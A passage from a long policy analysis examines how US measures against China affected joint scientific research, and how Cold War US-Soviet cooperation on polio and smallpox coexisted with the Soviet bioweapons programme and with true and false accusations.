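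They also could not tell whether the work got worse or other scientists became less willing to cite it. Chinese readers may account for some of the fall in citations. In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) found that after 2016 research teams in China cited American papers less, compared with British ones, by about 6.5% of the usual American share. An American with Chinese partners probably has more Chinese readers to lose, so her citations could fall even if her work were just as good.

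The pandemic is the most obvious alternative explanation for the decline. China closed its borders in 2020, which would have hurt Americans who relied on Chinese laboratories more than those who relied on German ones. Jia and colleagues answer that the decline began in 2019 and that removing papers about COVID-19 made no difference. The early start supports their case, but papers published in 2019 were still being cited during the pandemic, so it could have affected their citation counts.

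The decline was larger in fields where NIH paid for more of the research, by 2.7 percentage points for each standard deviation, and in fields with more joint American and Chinese work, by 6.0 points. The first pattern points to NIH as a cause, because border closures would not be expected to hurt NIH-funded fields in particular. The second pattern is larger but less informative about the cause, since border closures would also do the most harm where joint work was most common.

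The decline was no larger at universities with publicly known investigations than at others. If the investigations caused the decline, they did so mostly by worrying people who were not under investigation. Asian and non-Asian scientists in the exposed group lost about the same share of citations overall, but Asian scientists lost about 7% more on NIH-funded work.

Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists at five institutions, about half of them of Chinese heritage. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, and one of these had almost closed the laboratory. Others had lost nothing directly but thought they had to choose between federal grants and Chinese partners, because any reporting mistake might lead to an investigation. Several had relied on equipment in China or recruited students through their partners there, and two thought they had done their best research with Chinese colleagues.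 The few who noticed little effect were not of Chinese heritage. The sample is too small to show how common these experiences are, but the interviews help explain how investigations of a few hundred scientists could change the behaviour of thousands.

### Were scientists afraid of investigations or of hostility?

Critics of blaming rivals could object that investigating scientists is different from accusing a rival state in a speech. Xie and colleagues provide some evidence on this difference. Between December 2021 and March 2022, they surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. The scientists could give several reasons. The most common was investigations by the US government, at 67%, followed by anti-Asian hate and violence, at 65%. Only 38% chose American officials' frequent attacks on the Chinese government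 or its policies.

Sixty-five percent of the scientists worried about collaborating with China. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Of those who wanted to avoid applying, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes in forms, and 66% worried that their Chinese collaborations would bring suspicion. Clearer forms and a chance to correct errors would address the most common fear, even if officials didn't change what they say about China.

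The survey probably exaggerates the fear. Chinese American professional associations distributed it for a group that scientists had founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest, so people who felt threatened had more reason to answer. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but two similar surveys had produced much the same results.

The evidence on what scientists did is less clear than the evidence on what they said. Xie and colleagues identified scientists with Chinese surnames who began publishing in the United States and later moved abroad. Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of the 2023 version of their study, reports that the number leaving each year rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and that departures increased by 75% after the China Initiative began. But departures had already been rising for years, partly because China was spending more on science. The study's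 2022 version gives yearly moves to China by field. In the life sciences, these moves grew by 34% in the three years before 2018 and by 22% in the three years after. In engineering and the physical sciences, they grew by more than 50% after 2018. If the investigations drove scientists to China, biologists do not seem to have been the main group to go, although NIH was investigating biologists.

Flynn and colleagues make a stronger case that hostility alone can do harm. They found that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes after 2016, two years before most of the formal measures. By 2019, ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States were publishing about 8% less than similar colleagues. The decline was about the same for those with no co-authors, grants or previous addresses in China. It also affected those with Chinese surnames and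 non-Chinese first names, who had probably grown up outside China. The data end in 2019, so the pandemic cannot explain these declines.

They infer that scientists were reacting to perceived hostility that began with Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. A general fear of anti-immigrant politics explains this less well, because Indian graduates remained as willing as before to stay in the country. But some of the early fear may have been fear of arrest, since prosecutions had begun before 2018. Federal agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, in May 2015 on charges that prosecutors dropped within months.

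Flynn and colleagues examined hostility over trade and stolen technology, and measured where people studied and how much they published. They did not examine whether scientists shared laboratory accident reports with Beijing. Still, their findings are the best evidence in this literature that hostile rhetoric can change scientists' behaviour before any rule requires it.

### Counting the joint papers

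*'All things are in flux'* (Marginson, 2021) shows that the number of papers Chinese scientists wrote with foreign partners rose almost fivefold between 2006 and 2018, while their total output nearly tripled. Even a levelling-off after 2018 would therefore have been a change from the earlier trend.

China was the most common foreign affiliation on NIH-funded papers from 2014 to 2020. By 2023 it was third, with 4,066 papers, behind Britain with 5,129 and Canada with 4,677, according to *International Research Collaboration Supported by the U.S. National Institutes of Health* (Kilmarx and Kyere, 2026). An earlier count found nearly 7,000 papers with Chinese co-authors in 2017. Some of the decline is not specific to China, because NIH-funded papers of all kinds fell by a quarter between 2021 and 2023. But collaboration with other rich countries held up much better.

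These counts include only papers that acknowledge NIH money. They leave out projects that continued with other funding, so they may overstate how much joint work was lost. In 2023 nearly half of the NIH-funded papers with Chinese co-authors had a first author based in China, a higher share than for any other leading partner. In biology the first author has usually done most of the laboratory work, so American laboratories that lost Chinese partners stood to lose much of the work behind their joint papers.

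China's own policies changed in the same years. Flynn and colleagues point out that in March 2020 the government stopped encouraging academics to publish in international journals. The five-year plans for 2021–25 and 2026–30 also omitted the separate section on international scientific cooperation in the previous plan, though the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, warns against reading this as a loss of interest.

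Aghion and colleagues found that the average American share of co-authors on Chinese papers fell sharply from 2018, while the European share kept rising. This suggests that neither closed borders nor an inward turn by Chinese scientists fully explains the American decline, since either should have reduced work with Europeans too. Compared with Chinese researchers who had worked closely with Europeans, those who had worked closely with Americans lost about 6% of their citations and 9% of their papers in leading journals. They also cite a 2021 survey in which 16% of American scientists with recent research involving China had ended or suspended a collaboration early. The most common reason, which 61% gave, was to distance themselves from collaborators in China because of the China Initiative.

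American measures very probably reduced joint research, including among people they did not target. It is much less certain how much of that reduction came from the accusations that accompanied the measures.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that favours tighter research security, welcomes similar figures. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* reports that joint work on critical technologies peaked in 2019 and then declined, which the institute takes as a sign that policies to stop China from exploiting open research are having an effect. The institute and the critics broadly agree about what happened but disagree about whether the lost projects were worth having.

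Publication counts cannot settle that for biosafety, because none of these studies separates virology, infectious disease or biosafety from the rest of the life sciences. The nearest field that Jia and colleagues single out is medical microbiology, which is among the most dependent on NIH money and so probably suffered more than most. But that field is broad, covering both stomach bacteria and Ebola. Some joint infectious-disease work continues. *Research advances and public health strategies in China on WHO priority fungal pathogens* lists the United States among Chinese researchers' frequent collaborators and finds that Chinese output on these fungi reached a record in 2024, but it does not give yearly numbers for the joint papers.

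Fewer joint papers could mean more safety if the missing ones would have described ways to make bird flu spread between mammals. But losing papers on early signs of a new outbreak would leave both countries worse off. Much of the most useful cooperation on biosafety also produces no papers, such as when a technician learns from a foreign colleague how to decontaminate a cabinet. A count of papers would not show whether such exchanges had stopped.

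### The case for the investigations

NIH had good reasons to ask questions. A funder needs to know who else is paying a scientist, to avoid funding the same work twice and to identify obligations the scientist might have to others. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Interference in NIH Research* notes that grant reviewers also read their competitors' unpublished ideas, which they agree to keep confidential.

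*Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases*, by Valdez, Runko and colleagues at NIH (2026), reports that NIH received allegations about 721 scientists between 2017 and 12 June 2026 and contacted institutions in 273 cases. About 89% of the cases concerned China. NIH found at least one serious violation, such as an undisclosed grant, patent or place in a foreign talent programme, in 236 of the 273 cases (86%), and no violation in 10. Institutions removed 179 of the scientists from NIH grants, and 122 of these lost or left their jobs. The government recovered, or reached agreements to recover, $39.6 million.

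Three scientists were convicted. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, had made false statements and committed tax offences. Song-Guo Zheng of Ohio State University went to prison for lying on grant applications while helping China develop scientific expertise. The third was Xiao-Jiang Li of Emory University, a member of China's Thousand Talents programme. The Van Andel Research Institute and the Cleveland Clinic settled civil claims.

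The China Initiative's failed prosecutions therefore do not show that scientists broke no rules. But almost all the violations concerned disclosure. NIH's categories cover hidden money, jobs and patents, and its summary describes no theft of pathogens or help with weapons. Disclosure violations are a poor measure of biological risk, because a scientist can hide a Chinese grant for arthritis research or share dangerous information with a Chinese colleague openly.

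A Canadian case is more relevant to biosecurity. In January 2021 the Public Health Agency of Canada dismissed Xiangguo Qiu, a virologist at the national laboratory in Winnipeg, and Canadian intelligence officers concluded that she had concealed close ties with Chinese institutions. Qiu had helped develop an Ebola treatment and had access to some of the world's most dangerous viruses. Her case gives governments a reason to check who works in such laboratories and what they send abroad, but a weaker reason to discourage joint papers in every branch of medicine.

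Like Anthropic's search of rival institutions, NIH's summary has no comparison group. The 273 cases are the ones NIH thought worth pursuing from a much larger number of allegations, and Valdez and colleagues do not report how often scientists with British or German partners omit similar information from their forms. Self-disclosure has become more common since 2020, which suggests that scientists now understand the rules better or fear them more.

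Some universities may have punished people on weak evidence. *Pandora's Box* (2024), a column in a psychiatry journal, reports that targeted institutions said they felt pressured to act, even when the evidence of deliberate wrongdoing was weak, because they feared losing NIH funding. In August 2024 Monica Bertagnolli, then NIH director, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers, but denied that the agency had discriminated.

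### Rules that name countries and rules that name risks

Since 2024 the American government has relied less on investigating individuals and more on general rules, some of which restrict particular countries and others particular kinds of research. China's rules differ from both types.

| Measure | Countries it names | Risks it names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US order of May 2025 and funding policy of July 2026 | "Countries of concern", such as China | Dangerous gain-of-function research |
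| NIH limits on foreign subawards, 2025 | None; they cover all foreign partners | None |
| NIH limits on data access, 2025 | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela | None beyond the type of data |
| US rule on sensitive data, 2025 | The same six | Large transfers of genetic and other personal data |
| Biosecure Act, 2025 | Companies tied to foreign adversaries | None |
| US-China science agreement, 2024 | China, as the partner | Leaves out critical and emerging technologies |
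| China's rules on human genetic resources | None; they cover all foreign parties | Export of samples and exploratory research |

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, and in other countries without adequate oversight. The July 2026 policy also combines restrictions based on risk with restrictions based on country. Its list of dangerous outcomes would rule out a hazardous project with any partner, but its ban on funding research in countries of concern applies regardless of the hazard. The ban would apparently prevent an American grant from funding a study in Wuhan of how often torn gloves lead to infections, just as it would for a study that makes a virus more dangerous. Critics can fairly object to the ban because it stops safety research for reasons unrelated to safety.

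The limits on subawards, the money that the main recipient of a grant passes on to a partner, also affect friendly countries. In May 2025 NIH said that it would stop issuing grants with foreign subawards until it had a new system for tracking the money, in which foreign partners would receive separate, linked awards. An American running a drug trial in South Africa had the same problem as one working with partners in Shanghai. Any estimate of how much joint research has been lost since 2025 because of rivalry with China would have to exclude the effect of this policy.

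NIH's limits on data access, by contrast, apply to six named countries. In April 2025 the agency barred institutions there from its controlled databases, which mostly hold genetic and medical information about people. The broader rule on sensitive data, issued under a 2024 order, took effect the same month and exempts some of the data that regulators need to approve drugs. Both rules protect Americans' privacy, and their defenders also fear that a rival could use the data for commercial or military advantage. The rules do little to keep pathogen genomes from anyone, since scientists publish most of those in open databases. But a Chinese team studying why some patients die of an infection would lose access to American patients' records that could help explain the deaths.

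The Biosecure Act's largest effect could be on drug development. It stops federal agencies from buying biotechnology equipment or services from listed companies, and limits their use by contractors and grant recipients in federal work. An early draft named five companies, but the final law gave the White House budget office a year, until December 2026, to publish a list. Many American drug developers pay Chinese firms to make ingredients or run tests, and moving that work takes time and money. But a country that depends on a rival's factories for vaccines could lose its supply in a crisis, which is a good reason to have other suppliers whether or not anyone accuses China of making weapons. The act has less to do with biosafety because it regulates purchases, and two governments could agree on how to report laboratory accidents without buying anything from each other.

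The science agreement is the only measure in the table meant to allow cooperation. The two countries first signed it in 1979. In December 2024 they renewed it for five years, but limited it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies. It could still cover ordinary work on how a virus infects a cell, but probably not joint tests of whether an AI model helps someone to make a pathogen, because the US government counts both AI and biotechnology among the excluded technologies. The agreement covers cooperation between the governments' own agencies, so American universities can still work with Chinese ones without it, although with less official support.

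### China's controls on samples and data

Chinese restrictions are older than most American ones. Since 1998 researchers have needed official permission to work with foreigners on what Chinese law calls human genetic resources, such as blood samples and the genetic information in them. A biosecurity law that took effect in 2021 reaffirmed the state's sovereignty over these resources. *Statistic tells* (Song, Liu and Meng, 2025) explains that the rules apply to every foreign party, including the Chinese subsidiaries of multinational companies, and that Hong Kong and Macau count as foreign.

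The authorities do enforce these rules. They revoked two permits held by AstraZeneca's Chinese subsidiary for transferring leftover samples without authorisation. In another case, a court convicted a defendant of trafficking in genetic material for organising the collection of pregnant women's blood and sending it to Hong Kong to determine fetal sex. Neither case involved weapons or the United States.

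The number of Chinese permits for international projects fell from 4,729 in 2022 to 1,871 in 2024, mostly because new rules in 2023 reduced the number of projects that need one. Clinical data, medical images and protein data no longer count as genetic resource information, and a clinical trial that exports no samples usually needs only registration. The permit figures are therefore a poor measure of China's willingness to cooperate. Song and colleagues found that American companies remained the most active foreign sponsors.

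The 2023 rules also vary with the type of project. Exporting samples or doing exploratory research still requires a permit, whoever the partner is, while lower-risk work faces fewer checks. This makes the rules closer than most of the American measures to what critics of country bans ask for, although they protect national ownership of genetic material at least as much as they protect safety.

The two systems together make it hard to pool data. A Chinese hospital can generally send genetic information abroad if it files a copy with the authorities, but an American hospital may be unable to send comparable records to China. Two teams could get around part of the problem by running the same analysis on their own patients and exchanging only the results. That would work for a question such as which treatment saves more lives, but not for a rare infection, where each country has too few patients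 to learn much alone.

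## Cooperation and deception between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia

In the 1950s, while the United States and the Soviet Union were preparing for war with each other, their virologists worked together to bring a polio vaccine to tens of millions of people. The two countries later supplied much of the money and most of the vaccine used to eradicate smallpox. Before that campaign ended, the Soviet Union had secretly begun building the largest biological weapons programme in history. Both critics and defenders of blaming rival states can find support in this record, and how much they find depends largely on what the two countries blamed each other for.

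### The polio vaccine trials

By the mid-1950s Albert Sabin, a virologist at the University of Cincinnati, had made an oral polio vaccine from weakened live virus. To show that it was safe, he needed to test it on millions of people who had never had a polio vaccine. Few American children still qualified, because Jonas Salk's injected killed-virus vaccine was already widely used. The Soviet Union had many unvaccinated children and a growing epidemic, with 17,000 to 22,000 cases a year between 1955 and 1958, according to *Trial Risks, Scientific Competition and Politicization* (Smirnova, 2023).

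Mikhail Chumakov, who directed a polio institute in Moscow, toured American laboratories early in 1956 with his wife, the virologist Marina Voroshilova, and Anatoly Smorodintsev of Leningrad. Albert Sabin visited the Soviet Union that June and later sent them his virus strains, and they exchanged methods and results for years. Smorodintsev began with small trials in Leningrad orphanages and had vaccinated about 1,200 children by July 1958. That December, Chumakov told Sabin that he had all his permits and was starting mass trials. The plan was to vaccinate 100,000 people, but more than 500,000 in Estonia, Lithuania and Kazakhstan received the vaccine in the first four months.

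About 15.2 million people in the Soviet Union took Sabin's polio vaccine in 1959 and more than 77 million in 1960, according to *Some results of the work on mass immunization in the Soviet Union* (1961). Most were between two months and 20 years old. Polio fell sharply in the regions that used Sabin's vaccine, whereas Salk's had done little to change the course of epidemics. The regions were not randomly assigned, so this was weaker evidence than a modern trial would give, but other countries soon had similar results.

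Both sides gained something they would have struggled to get alone. Soviet officials got a polio vaccine that cost 10 kopecks for three doses, compared with 4 rubles for Salk's. The collaboration also gave Sabin the evidence he could not collect at home, and the United States licensed his vaccine in 1962 and used it for three decades.

Both governments monitored the scientists throughout. Scientific American's *Revealed* recounts that Soviet and American agents followed Sabin around the Soviet Union. Sabin reported to the US Army on his conversations with the Soviet visitors and to the State Department on the laboratories he had seen. He also needed the Defense Department's permission to send Chumakov the strains, which some defence officials feared could be useful in weapons work. American officials thus handled a dual-use risk by checking what Sabin shared, and they also learned something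 about Soviet virology.

Most Soviet resistance to the vaccine had little to do with the Cold War. Chumakov's son says that his father got around a hostile health ministry by using a Kremlin telephone without authorization to ask Anastas Mikoyan, a member of the ruling Politburo, for permission. That story has only one source, but Smirnova found archival evidence of the ministry's hostility. Officials had reason to be careful, because early in 1958 inspectors had reported live virus in a batch of supposedly killed vaccine from Chumakov's institute. A Hungarian paediatrician who visited Moscow, though, remembered a few Soviet virologists wondering whether the Americans had sent the vaccine to destroy Soviet children.

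The project also survived a public accusation. In June 1959 the Soviet newspaper *Izvestia* wrote that the "wolf laws of capitalism" had kept the vaccine out of American trials, and gave the impression that Smorodintsev had invented it. American papers reprinted the article, which put Sabin in an awkward position at home. He asked his partners to correct the article, Chumakov promptly took his side, and the Soviet delegation apologised at a WHO meeting. The partners could repair the relationship because they trusted one another and because the accusation concerned greed and credit rather than weapons.

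Many Western scientists did not believe the Soviet results, so the WHO sent Dorothy Horstmann, a polio specialist at Yale, to inspect the trials in the autumn of 1959. She judged the vaccine safe and the case monitoring sound, but had difficulty judging how well the vaccine worked because many of the children had already received Salk's vaccine. Her visit gave sceptics a better reason to accept the data than Sabin's friendship with Chumakov did.

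Some parts of these trials should not be copied. Smorodintsev tested the vaccine on orphans, and the authorities began mass vaccination before the trials had finished. The work moved quickly partly because few people could object under that political system.

### The end of smallpox

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the WHO's member states to rid the world of smallpox. The Soviet Union had wiped out the disease at home by 1936, but travellers still brought in hundreds of cases a year, especially across the borders with Iran and Afghanistan. Zhdanov offered 25 million doses a year of freeze-dried vaccine, which would keep in hot countries. The American delegation showed little interest. Manela explains in *A Pox on Your Narrative* that the United States was already paying for a campaign against malaria and saw the proposal as a Soviet attempt to take the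 lead.

For several years the smallpox programme had an annual budget of only $100,000 to $200,000. By 1965 the malaria campaign was failing and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries, so President Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States would help to end smallpox within a decade. An intensified programme began in 1967, when the disease was still killing about two million people a year.

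Cold War rivalry helped secure funding for smallpox eradication. President Johnson spoke of international cooperation, but one official in his administration justified the health programmes to Americans by calling disease and poverty the "best breeding place for Communism". CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* describes how the superpowers kept competing for influence in developing countries during the campaign. This supports the view that fear of a rival can lead a state to fund useful work, even work done jointly with that rival.

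The Soviet Union gave about 1.4 billion doses of smallpox vaccine directly to other countries between 1958 and 1979, and the United States gave about 190 million. The Soviet Union also gave nearly 300 million doses through the WHO. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of the WHO's official history, values Soviet contributions from 1967 to 1979 at $8.8 million and American ones at $25 million, out of international spending of about $98 million. But those figures are based on an average vaccine price of $17 per thousand doses, while industrialised countries spent $30 to $40 to make that many. At that cost, the 1.4 billion Soviet doses alone were worth $42 million to $56 million. The United States also paid the largest share of the WHO's own budget, so both countries were major contributors, rather than one merely helping with the other's project.

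After American and Soviet leaders approved the smallpox eradication programme, they paid it little attention. Donald Henderson, the American who ran it from Geneva, dealt mainly with Soviet health officials such as Dmitry Venediktov, who told him that Moscow had "checked you out" and found him honest. When some Soviet vaccine was found to be of poor quality, Henderson protected the programme by settling the matter privately and telling colleagues not to discuss it in public. Working through the WHO also let both governments share the success without conceding it to each other.

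Henderson remembered only one political quarrel, over a phrase about the "final inch" from a novel by the Soviet dissident Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. Staff had used the phrase to encourage one another, and a Soviet co-author had it removed from the final report. Manela thinks the archives show that the relationship was more fragile than Henderson described. Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, object more broadly to accounts centred on the Cold War and on Americans. They show that national campaigns had already made substantial progress between 1958 and 1967. Most of the more than 150,000 people who did the fieldwork came from the affected countries, many of which had no stake in the superpowers' rivalry.

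The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. The last outbreak came a year later in Birmingham, England, where a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory fell ill and died. That laboratory was more dangerous that year than any rival state's, although no one suspected Britain.

Cooperation on polio and smallpox shows that two hostile governments can work together on biology. It is weaker evidence about the effects of blame. Americans called the Soviet Union a tyranny and a military threat, but they did not accuse it of spreading either disease, and few people in Moscow accused the United States of doing so.

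### A weapons programme behind the cooperation

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) explains that Soviet leaders decided at about the same time to build a large new programme around genetic engineering. The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972 but continued the programme. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, many of them under Biopreparat, which looked from outside like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Western governments learned the programme's full scale only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

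American accusations can't explain why the programme began, because Washington made few of them in public before 1980 and had just given up its own weapons. But false beliefs about the United States may have made the programme bigger. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for a history of the programme. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports their conclusion that officials had increased anthrax production because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing the same. That fits the spiral model. But Soviet leaders still feared an American programme after the United States had renounced its weapons, so a milder American tone would probably not have reassured them. Since the treaty has no inspections, they had no way to check whether the fear was justified and little reason to admit inspectors themselves.

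In 1992 a senior figure in the Soviet weapons programme revealed that the country had developed a highly lethal strain of smallpox as a weapon and stored a large amount of it, according to the history website Not Even Past. Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat official who defected that year, later wrote that the strain came from a Soviet medical team that had gone to India to help with smallpox eradication. If he was right, the weapons programme got one of its most dangerous pathogens from joint health work. Eradication also made smallpox a more effective weapon, because countries stopped vaccinating their people. Zhdanov himself chaired a scientific council that helped to guide the weapons research, according to the memoirs of Igor Domaradskij, who served under him.

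The eradication campaign was still worthwhile, because smallpox had been killing about two million people a year and the weapon, as far as anyone knows, killed very few. But a partner's sincerity in one project is weak evidence of what else its government is doing. Henderson's Soviet colleagues delivered what they had promised, and most of them probably knew nothing about Biopreparat.

### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

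An anthrax outbreak that began in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979 killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city and asked the Soviet government about it in March 1980, but the government continued to blame meat for more than a decade. In 1988 it sent doctors to the United States to present evidence for that explanation.

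Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, found the Soviet claim that contaminated meat had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk plausible until he could investigate there. In 1992 and 1993, his team interviewed families and worked out where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory. Farm animals had died further along the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April 1979. Only an airborne release explained the pattern. By then President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in the region during the outbreak, had acknowledged that the military was responsible.

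The accusation was therefore right, and politeness would not have uncovered the truth. Fear of blame contributed to the cover-up, but mainly because the Soviet Union was guilty of something much worse than an accident. A government whose legal laboratory had an embarrassing leak might respond better to an offer of confidentiality. Outsiders can't easily tell which kind of government they are dealing with, and in this case independent scientists settled the question only after the Soviet Union, which had hidden the evidence, collapsed.

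### Charges that were false or remain disputed

In 1952, during the Korean War, the Soviet Union, China and North Korea accused the United States of dropping insects infected with plague and cholera. The charge had some initial plausibility because the United States had shielded Japanese germ-warfare scientists from prosecution in return for their data. An international commission led by the British biochemist Joseph Needham accepted the charge, relying heavily on evidence from Chinese and North Korean officials. Soviet documents that surfaced in 1998 describe that evidence as fabricated, and *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* calls all the Soviet germ-warfare charges against the United States fabrications. A few historians still defend the Korean charge, partly because the documents are copies, but most regard it as false.

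That charge is an important test of whether blame hinders cooperation. It was extremely serious and probably a lie, yet Soviet virologists were visiting Sabin's laboratory less than four years later. By then Stalin had died, his successors wanted better relations, and polio was spreading. Blame evidently didn't make cooperation impossible once leaders had other reasons to want it. Perhaps the visits would have started sooner without the accusation, but Stalin's death is a simpler explanation for the timing.

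The United States also made a doubtful accusation. In September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig said it had evidence that the Soviet Union and its allies were using fungal toxins in Southeast Asia. Refugees from Laos had described a "yellow rain" falling from aircraft and making people sick. But the yellow spots on the leaves they brought out were largely pollen, and Meselson and other scientists argued that the spots were wild honeybee droppings. The British defence laboratory at Porton Down could not find the toxins in its own samples. The United States has never withdrawn the charge, and some analysts still think the refugees' illnesses point to an attack.

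Meselson thus doubted two American accusations against the Soviet Union, one about yellow rain and one about Sverdlovsk. His doubts about yellow rain have held up fairly well, but those about Sverdlovsk were wrong. Because the US government made both accusations in the same years, a careful reader could not tell which to believe from the government's record or the Soviet Union's character, but could tell from the leaves and maps.

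The Soviet campaign blaming the United States for AIDS gives the most direct evidence that blame can affect cooperation. In 1983 a pro-Soviet newspaper in India printed an anonymous letter claiming that the Pentagon had created the disease. From 1985 Soviet and East German intelligence officers spread the story, which appeared in dozens of countries. Then AIDS reached the Soviet Union, whose scientists wanted American help. In 1987 American officials warned that the campaign was endangering cooperation on AIDS research. That autumn prominent Soviet scientists disowned the story in *Izvestia*, and Soviet media repeated it much less afterwards. In 1992 the head of Russian foreign intelligence, Yevgeny Primakov, acknowledged his service's part in the campaign.

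An accusation did hinder cooperation, as critics of blame would expect. But the Americans were willing to withhold cooperation, which gave Moscow a reason to stop lying. They would have lost that leverage if they had promised to continue every joint project no matter what Moscow said.

### Paying for former weapons laboratories

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, thousands of weapons scientists went unpaid, and their institutes stored dangerous organisms with poor security. Congress created a programme, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, to secure Soviet weapons. It focused mainly on nuclear arms at first and later expanded its biological work. The United States, Russia, Japan and the European Union also set up a centre in Moscow to pay former weapons scientists for civilian research.

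Here a correct accusation helped bring about cooperation. Without the defectors and Yeltsin's admissions, Congress would have had little reason to pay Russian microbiologists, and the institutes could not have explained why they needed the money.

Cooperation had some visible results. In Kazakhstan, the United States paid to dismantle a factory at Stepnogorsk that Soviet planners had designed to make hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime. In 2002 an American-led team destroyed anthrax that the Soviet military had buried on an island in the Aral Sea. Other funding went to fences, alarms and inventories. Zilinskas lists the virology centre VECTOR among the main Soviet offensive facilities of the 1980s. Its scientists later advised the WHO on laboratory security, and foreign contracts and visits helped to open the centre to outsiders.

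Whether the programme kept scientists from selling their skills was harder to measure. Iran was trying to recruit them in the 1990s, but nobody can know how many would have gone without a grant. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) reports that American participants thought the personal and institutional relationships might do a great deal to stop the spread of weapons expertise. They were well placed to judge, although they had an interest in the programme's success.

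Auditors were less confident. In 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, warned that the money could sustain Russia's biological weapons infrastructure and help scientists maintain skills they might use for weapons. In 2007 it examined a related Energy Department programme for weapons scientists of all kinds and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 people it checked had never claimed weapons experience, and that some were too young to have worked for the Soviet Union.

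The biggest gap in cooperation was in the military laboratories. In 1992 Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to allow visits to suspicious sites. Teams visited several civilian sites, but the arrangement broke down before they reached the military ones. Twenty years later the most important facilities were still closed to outsiders, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Anatoly Serdyukov, then Russia's defence minister, told Vladimir Putin about a plan to develop weapons based on new principles, including "genetic" ones, and the government later deleted the remark from the public transcript, as Zilinskas and Mauger (2018) recount. The remark is too vague to establish that a programme exists, but it helps explain why suspicion persisted after two decades of cooperation.

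The United States and Russia continued to work together on health for a time. *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy* (Hotez, 2017) describes a presidential commission, set up in 2009, that covered polio, malaria and other health problems. But Russia let its main threat-reduction agreement with the United States expire in 2013, and the United States suspended the commission in 2014 after Russia seized Crimea. The war did more to end this cooperation than any accusation about biological threats.

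### Russia's claims about Georgia and Ukraine

The United States had also paid for laboratories elsewhere in the former Soviet Union, including a public health laboratory in Tbilisi, Georgia, that opened in 2011 and was named after Senator Lugar. In 2018 Russian officers alleged that it was a cover for weapons research and that people had died there in secret drug tests. Georgia invited foreign experts to visit, and those who came found nothing to support the allegations. Russia declined to take part and kept repeating them. Openness may persuade neutral governments, but an accuser who benefits from an accusation can ignore the evidence against it.

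Russia made a much larger claim in March 2022, days after it invaded Ukraine. Its officers said that Pentagon-funded laboratories in Ukraine had been developing biological weapons, and that some had studied how birds and bats might carry diseases into Russia. The Pentagon said it had spent about $200 million since 2005 on 46 Ukrainian laboratories, clinics and diagnostic sites, to make them safer and better at detecting outbreaks. As a routine biosafety precaution, the WHO had advised Ukraine to destroy dangerous pathogens so that shelling could not release them. Russia presented records of that destruction as evidence of a cover-up.

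Russia then called a formal consultative meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention's members, only the second in the treaty's history. At the meeting, held in Geneva in August and September 2022, American and Ukrainian officials answered Russia's questions. Most of the countries that spoke were unconvinced by Russia's allegations, and the meeting ended without an agreed conclusion. Russia next asked the UN Security Council to set up a commission of inquiry. On 2 November, only Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

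Russia's documents showed that the United States had funded the laboratories and that some of them held dangerous pathogens. Neither government had hidden this, and any laboratory that diagnoses anthrax will have samples of it. The documents did not show weapons work, and the UN's disarmament chief said that her office knew of no weapons programme. Still, ten abstentions suggest that many governments prefer not to take sides when no neutral inspector can settle the question. Georgia and Ukraine continued their partnership with the United States despite the accusation.

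Pentagon funding made Russia's accusations easier to make. The Pentagon ran the programme because the work had grown out of an earlier programme to dismantle weapons, but "the Pentagon funds biological laboratories near Russia" is true and sounds sinister. If a health ministry had paid for the same freezers, Russia would have had less to support its accusations. Anyone who treats Chinese military funding as proof of weapons work is reasoning much as the Russian officers did.

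### What separates the cases

Cooperation seems to have depended on whether both governments feared the same danger, whether one blamed the other for it, whether each could check the other's work, and whether the material they shared could help make a weapon. These conditions seem to have mattered more than how hostile the two governments were in general.

| Joint work | Shared danger | Blame for that danger | Outside checks | Use in weapons |
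| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polio, 1956–60 | Epidemics in both countries | Only private suspicions | A WHO visit to the trials | Low, though officials worried |
| Smallpox, 1958–80 | Imported cases | None of note | WHO laboratories tested vaccine | Low for vaccine, high for virus samples |
| AIDS, 1985–87 | A new epidemic | Soviet media blamed the Pentagon | Scientists could compare evidence | Low |
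| Former weapons sites in Russia, from 1991 | Theft and sale of expertise | Russia had admitted the Soviet programme | Good at civilian sites, absent at military ones | High |

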